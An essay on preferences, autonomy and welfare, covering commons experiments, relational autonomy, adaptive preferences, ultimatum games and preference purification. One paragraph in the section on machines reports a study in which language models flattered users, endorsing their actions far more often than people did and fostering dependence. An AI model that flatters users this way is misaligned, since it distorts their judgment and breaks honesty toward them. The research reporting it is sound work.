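In the main version of their game, eight people each received 25 tokens in every round. A token put into a safe fund always earned 5 points. A token put into the common resource earned 23 − 0.25X points, where X was the total number of tokens the group put there. The experimenters converted points into money. When X was 40, with 5 tokens from each player, a player who added one more token raised her own earnings from the resource by 11.5 points, more than the 5 points she could get from the safe fund. But she also reduced the other seven players' combined earnings by 8.75 points.

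The group gained most when it put in 36 tokens. Each token then earned 14 points, 9 more than in the safe fund, for a total gain of 324. In the Nash equilibrium, each player put in 8 tokens, for a total of 64. Each token then earned 7 points, 2 more than in the safe fund, for a total gain of 128, about 40% of the maximum.

Talking should not help selfish players in a game with a known last round. In that round, a player gains by breaking any promise, so everyone overuses the resource. Players who expect this have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Selfish players should not fine each other in the last round either, because imposing a fine means paying a fee and getting nothing back. The same backward reasoning rules out fines in earlier rounds.

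The results were different. The table gives the average share of the maximum gain that groups achieved, before and after the cost of fees and fines:

| Condition | Share of maximum gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines set up by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
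| One discussion, fines adopted by the group | 93% | 90% |

Players who could not talk to each other did even worse than the equilibrium prediction. A single discussion more than doubled the gain, although nothing forced players to keep their promises. Fines on their own reduced overuse, but players spent so much on fining each other that they ended up worse off than without the option. Fines worked best in groups that had agreed on a plan and chosen to enforce it with fines, because players then rarely had to impose any. Those groups may have been more cooperative from the start, so their choice to use fines may not fully explain their success.

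*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that communication again did better than penalties in a game where participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens that stood for a natural resource. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom summarized the laboratory work by saying that isolated, anonymous people overharvest and that simply letting them talk reduces this.

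In the 1992 game, the resource was fully restored every round, so overuse could not destroy it. James Walker and Roy Gardner ran a version in which heavy use could destroy it permanently, and groups that could not talk usually destroyed it quickly.

How much this damages the standard model depends on why talking works. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five explanations, several of which may be true at once. Discussion may help people understand the game, or reveal who is likely to cooperate. Neither explanation requires a new theory of choice, because in both cases discussion changes only what a player knows. Discussion may also let people make commitments to each other or create norms, and then a player may keep her word even in the last round, when breaking it would earn her more. Finally, talking may make people think of themselves as a group. If they then reason as a team, each will put in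 only her share of the 36 tokens.

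## Autonomy that depends on social relations (from 2000)

In Ostrom's experiments, a few minutes of conversation changed how people used a shared resource. Parents, spouses and teachers influence a person for years, and affect what she wants as well as what she does. Theories of relational autonomy try to explain when choices shaped in this way are still her own.

### Why feminists distrusted autonomy and then rebuilt it

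Feminist philosophers at first distrusted autonomy as a masculine ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, they thought it assumed a self-sufficient person, much like the separative self that England and Kilbourne found in economics. Alison Jaggar (1985) and Lorraine Code (1991) doubted that such self-sufficiency was worth promoting. Most men described as self-made have relied on other people to feed them, teach them and look after their children.

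But if feminists gave up the idea of autonomy on the grounds that it meant rejecting close relationships, women who valued theirs could not claim the social and political advantages of being autonomous. Feminists also wanted to explain how oppression can damage a person's choices even when nobody is forcing her. From the late 1980s, Diana Meyers, Paul Benson and others therefore began to rebuild the concept.

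The turning point was *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection in which the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought this work together and classified it. In *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) credit them with giving the idea a structured form within Western philosophy, but note that it also appears in earlier communitarian traditions such as Ubuntu.

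### Two ways to classify the theories

Relational theories differ on how autonomy depends on other people. On causal accounts, relationships develop or damage the abilities that make a person autonomous, much as a piano teacher helps to cause a skill that her pupil still has after the lessons end. On constitutive accounts, certain relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is, much as a person's marriage partly consists of their spouse and ends when that spouse dies.

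*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) uses an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana to illustrate the difference between causal and constitutive accounts. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but only one of them lives in a society that would let her leave. If their abilities are the same, they are equally autonomous on a causal account, whereas the woman who could leave can count as more autonomous on a constitutive account.

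Stoljar (2017), in *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*, discusses a more extreme case from Joseph Raz (1986), in which a woman is alone on a desert island with a carnivorous animal that is hunting her. She may reason perfectly well, but Raz concluded that she does not lead an autonomous life because she has to devote all her attention to surviving.

Theories also differ over whether autonomy limits what a person can want. A review of the philosopher John Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a military code of honor that demands unconditional obedience to superiors. On a procedural account, a soldier can follow this code autonomously if he has reflected on it properly and endorses it. On a strongly substantive account, he may lack autonomy because of what he endorses, however well he has reflected.

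Weakly substantive accounts require a certain attitude to oneself, such as self-respect or self-trust, but do not forbid any particular preference. Benson (1994) described an excitable, passionate woman whose physician husband treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him, and the medical establishment shares his view, so she comes to believe she is incompetent. She can still reason, but Benson held that she lacks autonomy because she no longer considers herself fit to answer for her own conduct.

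### The Deferential Wife

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described the Deferential Wife, a case that most of these theories now use as a test. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She agrees that women are at least men's equals in mind and body, but she believes a wife's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud of doing it well.

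The axioms of decision theory do not distinguish a wife who adopts her husband's preferences from anyone else. If he ranks Boston above Chicago and Chicago above Denver, so does she, and her ranking is complete and transitive because his is.

Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, keeps the case difficult by adding that the husband does not threaten his wife and that she would defer even if she had good alternatives. A woman who defers because a divorce would ruin her is more like someone who hands her purse to a mugger, since the obstacle is outside her.

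#### Four verdicts

Marilyn Friedman's account is procedural and causal. A person acts autonomously if she acts on wants she endorses on reflection, so a wife who has thought about her life and cares most about serving her husband can be autonomous. Friedman thinks even a woman who stays with an abusive husband out of religious conviction can be autonomous, though she warns that choices made under coercion are less likely to show what someone really cares about. Such women meet the threshold for autonomy, but they are less autonomous than women who reject norms that devalue autonomy.

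Andrea Westlund thinks autonomy is a disposition to answer for one's commitments when others challenge them. In her doctoral dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), she argues that extreme deference undermines this disposition. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, she adds that she was never strongly tempted by the idea that a "true" self has to be in charge. If a friend asks the Deferential Wife why her own friendships matter so little, and she can only report what her husband thinks, she is not autonomous. But a religious woman who accepts subordination and responds to her critics can be autonomous even if they never convince her.

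Westlund regards her account as constitutive because it defines autonomy by reference to other people's perspectives. Khader classifies it as internal because a person can have the disposition it requires even if no one ever questions her.

Oshana's account is constitutive in a more demanding way, because it requires actual power over the important matters in one's life. Oshana writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". By the same reasoning, a competent prisoner who has just gone free is autonomous even if he wishes he were back in prison, because he now controls his own life.

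Stoljar's earlier account, from the 2000 collection, is strongly substantive. Daventry (2020) explains in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* that the Deferential Wife is not autonomous under this account because she acts on a false norm that ties a woman's worth to her ability to please men.

Changing the details of the case separates the four accounts. In the table, "yes" means that the account allows her to be autonomous:

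| Version of the case | Friedman | Westlund | Oshana | Stoljar (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses serving her husband on reflection, but can only repeat his reasons | Yes | No | No | No |
| She endorses it and defends it in her own words | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| She rejects the role, but her husband controls her money and movements | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In 2014 Stoljar argued instead that an autonomous person must be able to break oppressive norms without loss. On that view, the third woman is not autonomous either.

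#### A choice and the life it leads to

Garnett argues that theories of psychological autonomy face a dilemma. If autonomy is rule by a person's own self, deference can be autonomous, because people can identify deeply with almost any value, including deference. If a theorist instead claims that some values are incompatible with autonomy even when they belong to a person's deepest self, the theorist has to explain why holding them is a failure to govern oneself and not just a mistake about what is valuable.

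Garnett's solution is to distinguish the choice of a life from the life itself. He defines deference as treating another person's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are for. Deference differs from love, since a loving wife might refuse to buy her husband cigarettes because she cares about his health, while a deferential one would buy them because he wants them. Garnett says the Deferential Wife may choose her marriage autonomously, but the life she chooses is less autonomous because her husband rules it.

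This explains why people have conflicting intuitions about her. It also lets a critic say that her life lacks something valuable without saying that she was incompetent to choose it. But it doesn't settle whether a friend or a government should give more weight to her choice or to the autonomy she gives up by making it.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

The Deferential Wife may never have wanted a different life, but other people stop wanting something because they cannot have it. A person has an adaptive preference when she has adjusted her wants to restricted or oppressive circumstances. Jon Elster's classic example (1983) is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them. Elster thought this process was unconscious and relieved the discomfort of wanting what one cannot get. He distinguished it from learning by experience that the grapes are sour.

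Others include preferences that come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum described Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with it.

Adaptive preferences can satisfy all the axioms. Suppose the fox ranks grapes above berries while he can reach both, and berries above grapes after someone raises the vine. Each ranking is coherent, but the second depends on his options, whereas economists normally specify preferences and options separately. If a gardener asks the fox whether to lower the vine, he will say it would do him no good. A gardener who believes him will leave the vine alone, and the fox will miss grapes he would have enjoyed. Adaptive preferences therefore make what a person says she wants a poor guide to what would benefit her, which weakens the authority of preference.

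They also cause problems for procedural theories. In Christman's later account, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Benson had already described an 18-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body. If she learned how the fashion industry had influenced her, she might still not object, because she would judge its influence by the standards it had taught her.

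However, some preferences that look adaptive are ordinary choices between poor options. Uma Narayan wrote about the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They recognize that this limits their education and mobility, but they value the propriety and standing it gives them. Khader adds that some depend on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on the women's visible purity. A woman who veils to protect that income may still want an education. To tell whether her preferences have adapted, an observer needs to know what she would choose if she had better options.

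### Does the theory insult the people it describes?

Christman (2004), in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves*, objected that constitutive accounts such as Oshana's build an ideal of equality into the definition of autonomy. If a person is autonomous only when nobody dominates her, then a woman who sincerely prefers a hierarchical religious life cannot live it autonomously. Christman considers this perfectionism, since it treats some values as valid for a person whether or not she accepts them. He agrees that oppressive relations usually destroy autonomy, but he thinks they do so because their victims cannot see themselves, without alienation, as even part authors of their lives.

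Stoljar replies that describing what autonomy requires does not commit anyone to a view about what the state should promote. Someone can hold that running marathons requires strong legs without thinking that the government should make people run. She also argues that Christman's own account is not neutral. On his account, people are autonomous only if a lack of education has not distorted their reflection, so a state that values autonomy has to educate girls as well as boys, which some citizens oppose.

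Her first reply shows that Oshana's definition does not by itself imply a policy. But most liberal governments already claim to value autonomy, so one that adopted the definition would have a reason to favor equality over hierarchical ways of life that some of its citizens sincerely prefer.

Stoljar also responds to the complaint that such a government would disrespect these citizens. She answers that respect depends on how the government reaches its decisions. For example, a committee can respect a member by listening to her and answering her arguments, even if it then votes against her.

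#### Khader's objection

Feminists want the concept of autonomy to give people an ideal to live by, and Khader thinks constitutive definitions do this badly when people use them in an unjust world. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of color. Lydia straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and acts agreeably, because colleagues and clients then see her as more competent and less aggressive.

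If autonomy means using the opportunities for success that her society offers, the ideal requires Lydia to go along with these expectations, which may reinforce them and her own oppression. If it means living as an equal, the ideal requires her to act as though the expectations did not exist, and she may lose cases and promotions for resisting that oppression.

Feminists also want to use the concept of autonomy to limit paternalism, or interference with people for their own good. The usual objection to coercing a competent adult for her own benefit is that it violates her autonomy. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, this objection protects them less than it protects the people who dominate them. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to preserve a person's autonomy.

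Khader also worries that if opportunities and self-government are parts of one good, a reformer may think new opportunities make up for taking away something a woman cares about, and so overlook the loss. Lydia, for example, may have come to enjoy her beauty routine, and a ban would take that from her even if it helped women in the long run.

#### Replies

Oshana answers that social conditions reduce people's autonomy, and that saying so in a theory does not harm them. Khader responds that people use moral concepts to justify what they do, so it matters which concepts philosophers recommend.

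Stoljar answered in 2014 that autonomy requires the freedom to depart from oppressive norms, so people need more options but don't have to use them. Khader points out that the state sometimes has to use coercion to provide an option. Clare Chambers, for instance, argued that banning breast implants may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts.

Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions: having the opportunities to run one's life, having the skills to do so (self-government), and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. On this view, the Pirzadi women could lack opportunities but have excellent judgment. Khader accepts that this separates opportunities from self-government, but says Mackenzie must explain which has priority when a policy improves one but worsens the other. If self-government always has priority, it begins to look like the core of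 autonomy.

Daventry replies to the charge of paternalism by distinguishing the right to govern oneself from actually doing so. A country can have the right to govern itself even while a foreign company controls most of what its government does. Similarly, a woman can have the right to make her own decisions even if her husband in fact makes them. Her lack of autonomy therefore doesn't give anyone else permission to decide for her.

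This means that a lack of autonomy does not by itself justify coercion. Khader's practical worry remains, because officials who read that a group of women is "not autonomous" may still treat that as a reason to coerce them, though how often they would do so is an empirical question.

### Experiments in fifteen small-scale societies

Both sides agree that social life affects what people want. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, compared behavior in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Their main experiment was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money and know this about each other, the second will accept any positive amount, so the first should offer the smallest amount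 possible.

No society matched this prediction. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Average offers from students in industrial countries are usually between 40% and 50%. Machiguenga responders almost never rejected low offers, while some Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues connected these rejections with local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it.

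Average offers were higher in societies where people's livelihoods depended more on cooperating with others outside their own families, and in societies where people bought and sold more in markets. Together, these two features accounted for about 68% of the variation between societies. In Lamalera, whaling requires large crews and strict rules for sharing the catch, whereas Machiguenga families mostly support themselves. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what people offered.

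The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 15 societies. The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of cause. People may learn to share by trading and whaling, or people who already share may find it easier to trade and hunt whales.

High offers do not always show generosity, either. Suppose a selfish player has $10 to divide. She is sure the other player will accept $5 and thinks there is a 50% chance he will accept $2. Offering $5 leaves her with $5, while offering $2 leaves her with an average of 0.5 × $8 = $4, so she offers half. Some of the variation between societies may therefore come from what people expect others to accept. The Machiguenga are harder to explain this way, because their offers averaged well above the minimum even though responders rarely rejected any offer.

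These results are strong evidence against assuming that everyone has the same selfish preferences. They also limit when economists can treat preferences as given. An economist predicting next week's offers in Lamalera can reasonably treat the whalers' preferences as fixed, but one judging a plan to replace whaling with wage labor cannot, because the plan might change those preferences.

The results do not show that anyone's preferences are incoherent or inauthentic. A whaler who learned from his crew to share may value sharing as deeply as he values anything. If a social origin made a preference inauthentic, hardly anyone would have authentic preferences.

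### An insurance decision

Kempt and colleagues use decision theory to show how other people influence a particular choice. In their example, a person chooses between premium health insurance, basic insurance and no insurance for the next ten years. She thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems, and her utilities are:

| | Health problems | No health problems |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 6 | 3 |
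| Basic | 4 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 10 |

The expected utilities are:

- Premium: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6
- Basic: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8
- None: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.0

So she goes without insurance. If p is the probability of health problems, the expected utilities are 3 + 3p for premium, 5 − p for basic and 10 − 10p for none. Premium becomes better than none when p is above 7/13, or about 54%.

Basic insurance never has the highest expected utility, because it beats premium only when p is below 1/2 and beats no insurance only when p is above 5/9. Someone with these utilities would choose it only under a rule that guards against the worst case, such as maximin, which picks the option with the best worst result. The worst result is 4 with basic, 3 with premium and 0 with no insurance, so maximin selects basic.

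A relative can influence this decision in three ways. Her aunt might tell her that a serious illness runs in the family, which raises her estimate of p to 60%. Her husband might say that he would worry constantly if she had no insurance, which lowers the utility of being healthy and uninsured from 10 to 5. Or her mother might persuade her to always prepare for the worst.

| What changes | Premium | Basic | None | Choice |
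|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 4.8 | 8.0 | None |
| Probability (aunt) | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | Premium |
| Utilities (husband) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | Basic |
| Decision rule (mother) | 3 | 4 | 0 | Basic |

The last row gives worst results, and the other rows give expected utilities. The husband and the mother lead her to the same choice, so someone who knew only that she bought basic insurance could not tell which of them had influenced her, or how.

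Decision theory can represent all three influences, but it cannot be used to determine which of them leaves the choice her own, because the numbers in the table are the same either way. The aunt may have given her accurate information about the family, or invented the illness because she sells insurance. The husband may be sincerely worried, or he may sulk whenever his wife makes a decision without him. The daughter may have thought about her mother's rule and accepted it, or she may be afraid to disobey.

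#### When influence supports autonomy

Kempt and colleagues reject the view that a person is autonomous only if she fills in her decision table alone, because nobody forms beliefs and values in isolation. They add that people on their own often misjudge small risks and give too little weight to the future, and that doctors, friends and relatives can help correct these errors. They think such help supports a person's autonomy if the finished table represents her underlying values and beliefs more authentically and with better reasoning. They contrast it with removing options or using incentives to change her payoffs.

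This contrast does not account for the dishonest aunt, who leaves every option and payoff in place and changes only a probability. The standard of authenticity does better, since a table based on a lie is not well reasoned. But it assumes that the woman has underlying values to compare the table with, and relational theorists say that other people helped to form those too. Applying the standard to the Deferential Wife requires knowing whether her husband's wishes count among her underlying values. Friedman would count them if the wife had endorsed them on reflection. For Oshana, even a table that represented the wife's values perfectly would not make her autonomous, because she would still be subservient.

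### Machines among a person's relations

Kempt and colleagues extend their argument to chatbots and other interactive machines, which they think can be part of the network of relations that supports a person's autonomy. Machines can explain risks more clearly or keep a person in touch with people far away. They can also help when the people around her don't. In their example, a young pregnant woman is inclined to have an abortion but cannot discuss it with her conservative family and friends. A chatbot could give her information about clinics and safety, help with her finances, and let her reflect on what she wants.

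They nevertheless deny that machines can replace human relationships. Current systems match a user's words and preferences with patterns from other people's data, and do not judge her character as a friend would. Nobody can sensibly blame a machine for bad advice, and it has no interests of its own. They conclude that we should not automate our relationships, though automation can support relational autonomy in other ways. They also warn that a system that profiles a user and solves her problem for her may hide her values from her.

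Later experiments suggest that chatbots don't always encourage reflection. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models and found they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

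## Whether people have stable preferences beneath their mistakes (from 2003)

A chatbot influences its user through advice, but people's choices can also shift without any advice, depending on how their options are presented. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler offered some students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median seller at $7.12.

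The difference between the sellers' figure of $7.12 and the choosers' figure of $3.12 is hard to justify. But as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, we cannot tell from this whether the first is too high or the second is too low. Suppose a university could give each student a mug at a cost of $5 per mug. The mugs would be worth more than they cost by the sellers' figure, but less by the choosers'.

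Hunger has a similar effect. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

Economists who judge people's welfare by their preferences usually infer those preferences from choices. If a worker would order an apple at two o'clock but a chocolate bar at five, these economists need some way to decide which order to count as the worker's preference. Engineers whose AI systems learn preferences from behavior have the same problem.

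### The cafeteria

The standard example comes from *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, by the legal scholar Sunstein and the economist Thaler (2003). A cafeteria manager knows that customers tend to take whatever food she displays most prominently, and that some of the food is healthier than the rest. She could arrange the counter in the way she thinks would make them best off. Opponents of paternalism would tell her to give customers what they would choose on their own. But if customers take cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front, their choice depends on her arrangement, and there is nothing they would choose on their own for her to give them.

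Sunstein and Thaler concluded that some paternalism is unavoidable and recommended a "libertarian" kind, which steers people towards better options without taking any away. In a shorter article from the same year, Thaler and Sunstein wrote that the constructive question is how to choose among paternalistic options. This goes a little too far, because some of the options are not paternalistic. The cafeteria manager in their example could arrange the food alphabetically, or to maximize her profit. Any arrangement would influence her customers, but she would not be choosing either of these for their own good.

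A manager who wants to help her customers needs a standard for what is better for them. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein said they wanted to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They thought people often make decisions that they would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The manager should therefore try to work out what her customers would choose under those conditions.

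Hausman calls this approach preference purification. It became common in behavioural welfare economics, which tries to measure welfare when people's choices are inconsistent. The approach still judges welfare by people's preferences, but it uses the preferences they would have if they made no errors rather than the ones their choices reveal.

Mistakes are sometimes easy to identify. A household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity because the tariffs are complicated has almost certainly made one. Infante and colleagues accept such cases because prices rank the options independently of anyone's judgment, which is not true of a choice between cake and fruit.

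### The agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues call one of the cafeteria's customers Joe. The manager can use Joe's purified preferences to choose a layout only if those preferences do not depend on the layout. If he would still want whichever food was in front after she had removed every error, his preferences would give her no basis for deciding which food to put there. Sunstein and Thaler assume without argument that purified preferences do not depend on the layout.

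The purified preferences also have to be Joe's own judgments. If his health settled what was good for him, the manager could ask a dietician and ignore his preferences. The consistency of his preferences therefore has to come from his own reasoning rather than from an outside measure such as health. So behavioural welfare economists must assume that Joe has a capacity to reason his way to consistent preferences, and that inattention, hunger and weak self-control interfere with it. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent, and compare the rest of Joe's psychology to a shell around it.

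They find no evidence for such an agent in psychology. Joe gives more weight to the pleasure of cake when the cake catches his attention, and to the benefits of fruit when the fruit does. The same process explains both choices, and calling one correct adds nothing to the explanation. Kahneman had argued in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

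A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists often call System 2, and the shell with the fast, automatic thinking of System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later and seems to help when System 1 runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

They then ask what would happen if someone removed all of Joe's limitations. Their SuperReasoner has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but the same feelings as Joe. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much enjoyment makes up for a given loss of health, and there may be no fact or calculation that settles this. If there is none, he can take whichever food is in front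 without making any error in reasoning. Joe's changing choices therefore do not show that he has made one either. (Taking the nearest food may even be a simple rule that works well when he is in a hurry.)

The argument depends on whether rational preferences have to be complete. Someone who thinks they do could require SuperReasoner to rank one food above the other, arbitrarily if necessary. But the manager would learn nothing about Joe from an arbitrary ranking, because SuperReasoner could just as well have made the opposite one.

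### Correcting choices between gambles

The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem that raises the same difficulty for the axioms. In Savage's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
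| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000), and the second implies the reverse. The two gambles in each pair differ only if one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, and in that case both pairs offer the same choice.

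Savage made the inconsistent choices when he first saw the problem. After rearranging the gambles as tickets in a table, he decided he preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4 and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but another person could reflect on the same table and give up her preference for gamble 1 instead, because the axioms show only that the two preferences are inconsistent.

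Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed a statistical way to correct such inconsistencies. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor first fits a model to those answers in which probabilities can count for more or less than their true size. For example, the step from 99% to certainty may count for more than the step from 10% to 11%. She then combines the utilities from this model with the true probabilities to choose a treatment.

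This treats the patient as if he had been wrong about the probabilities. Infante and colleagues object that people who face Allais's problem know the probabilities, because the experimenter has told them. They accept the doctor using the method to fit untidy answers to a usable model, which they call regularisation, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

### Joe at the mirror

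Hausman replied in 2016 that purification does not need an inner agent. Suppose Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts show that health matters more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and so his choice of cake is a mistake. Joe can confirm or dispute this account of what matters most to him.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by adding to the story. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. When he looks in the mirror and thinks about his waistline, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had been short of money at the cafeteria and had to settle for cheaper fruit, he would have regretted missing the cake. Hausman has to assume that the Joe at the mirror is the one who reasons correctly. Asking Joe which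 of the two is his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that even two apparently neutral methods can give conflicting results. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one when asked to pick between them, but put a higher price on the other when asked to value each separately.

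Their answer succeeds against Hausman's example as they retell it. It is less convincing for someone who regrets the cake in nearly every context except the cafeteria. Most of the evidence then suggests that the customer would rather eat fruit, so the manager could have good, though not conclusive, grounds for thinking so.

### Consistency without an inner agent

Defenders of purification have since defined purified preferences without assuming any special capacity for reasoning. They use an idea of rationality associated with the philosopher John Broome, that a person is rational if her beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she came to have them. On this definition, Joe's purified preferences are those he would have if all his attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones.

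Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he must choose fruit over cake to do so, and knows the choice is up to him. If he intends to take the cake anyway, his attitudes conflict. Replacing that one intention with an intention to take the fruit makes them consistent. We can say this without claiming that a hidden part of Joe wanted fruit all along, just as a friend can point out a contradiction in his beliefs without claiming that he secretly knew better.

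One objection is that satisfying preferences Joe does not have may not benefit him. Defenders reply that preferences are only evidence about a person's welfare, and that a consistent version of Joe may give better evidence than the actual Joe. This reply is close to Hausman's own view, and it implies that even purified preferences no longer determine what is good for Joe.

A more serious problem is that several equally small changes may each make Joe consistent. He could take the fruit, or keep the cake and intend to stay healthy only on most days. If he already thinks that an occasional cake will do him no harm, his attitudes do not conflict and there is nothing to purify. The defence therefore answers the charge of bad psychology, but the manager cannot use it to decide what to do about the Joe whom Infante and colleagues described.

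*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) appeals to plans instead. It applies the idea of value-based preferences to Joe's case, and calls people who choose according to their plans resolute. If Joe has planned to eat fruit this week, the manager has a reason to put fruit in front, because that helps Joe keep to his plan. The article does not claim that value-based preferences cover every choice, and the manager has no such reason when a customer arrives without a plan.

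### Which value to give up

Economists still disagree about how to infer welfare from inconsistent choices. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026, online 2025) argue that economists should state the values behind their judgments. One such value, normative individualism, makes each person the judge of her own welfare. Normative context-independence means that what is good for her does not change with irrelevant details, such as the layout of a counter. Consumer sovereignty means that her choices show what is good for her.

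Joe's choices change with the layout, so the last two values cannot both hold, and an economist has to give up or weaken at least one. Purification weakens consumer sovereignty because it overrides some of Joe's choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev warn that defining welfare in advance, for instance as good health, may violate normative individualism, which they consider arguably the most desirable value to keep. To preserve it while allowing for people's errors, they propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty called consumer autonomy.

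### Measuring opportunity instead of welfare

Robert Sugden had already proposed in 2004 that economists rank people's opportunities instead of the things they choose. According to his opportunity criterion, a person is better off when she gets new options and keeps all her old ones. If the cafeteria sells cake and fruit and then adds soup, Joe gains an opportunity, whatever he chooses. The criterion does not require consistent preferences, and Sugden has argued that competitive markets are good at providing such opportunities even when preferences are unstable.

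This no longer treats people's preferences as an authoritative measure of their welfare, though it still protects their freedom to choose. Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens rather than to a planner who looks after them. In his approach, the manager should offer food that customers want and will pay for. The criterion gives her no reason to put either the cake or the fruit in front.

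The criterion often gives no answer. For example, it cannot compare a menu of cake and fruit with one of fruit and soup, because neither contains the other. People may also want fewer options, and Christian Schubert objected in 2015 that the criterion gives no positive value to restrictions people impose on themselves. A man trying to give up sugar, for instance, might look for a cafeteria that sells no cake.

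#### Whether autonomy is a separate value

Schubert, Shaun Hargreaves Heap, Malte Dold and other critics also think Sugden pays too little attention to how people form their preferences. They want economists to value autonomy in its own right, alongside welfare, efficiency and equality. Hargreaves Heap, for example, wants public policy to support the schools, media and arts that help people reflect on what to prefer.

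Some of these critics rely on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. In an early experiment, Deci (1971) had students solve interesting puzzles in three sessions, with magazines to read if they preferred. In the second session, he paid some of them for solving puzzles. In the third, he paid nobody, and the students he had paid earlier spent less time on the puzzles than the others did. Deci and Ryan later took activities that people do for interest, fun or challenge as the model of self-determined action.

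Sugden (2023), in *Self-realisation and usefulness*, objects that this makes play the ideal form of human life and overlooks the satisfaction of being useful. He and his wife wash the dishes together every evening. He does it because he wants them clean, which is the purpose of washing up. He doesn't feel under pressure to wash them, but he would never dirty clean dishes for the fun of washing them again. The writer Primo Levi recalled a more extreme case, an Italian bricklayer at Auschwitz who hated the Germans but still built their walls straight and solid. In Sugden's view, the bricklayer took on the purpose of bricklaying without endorsing what the walls were for.

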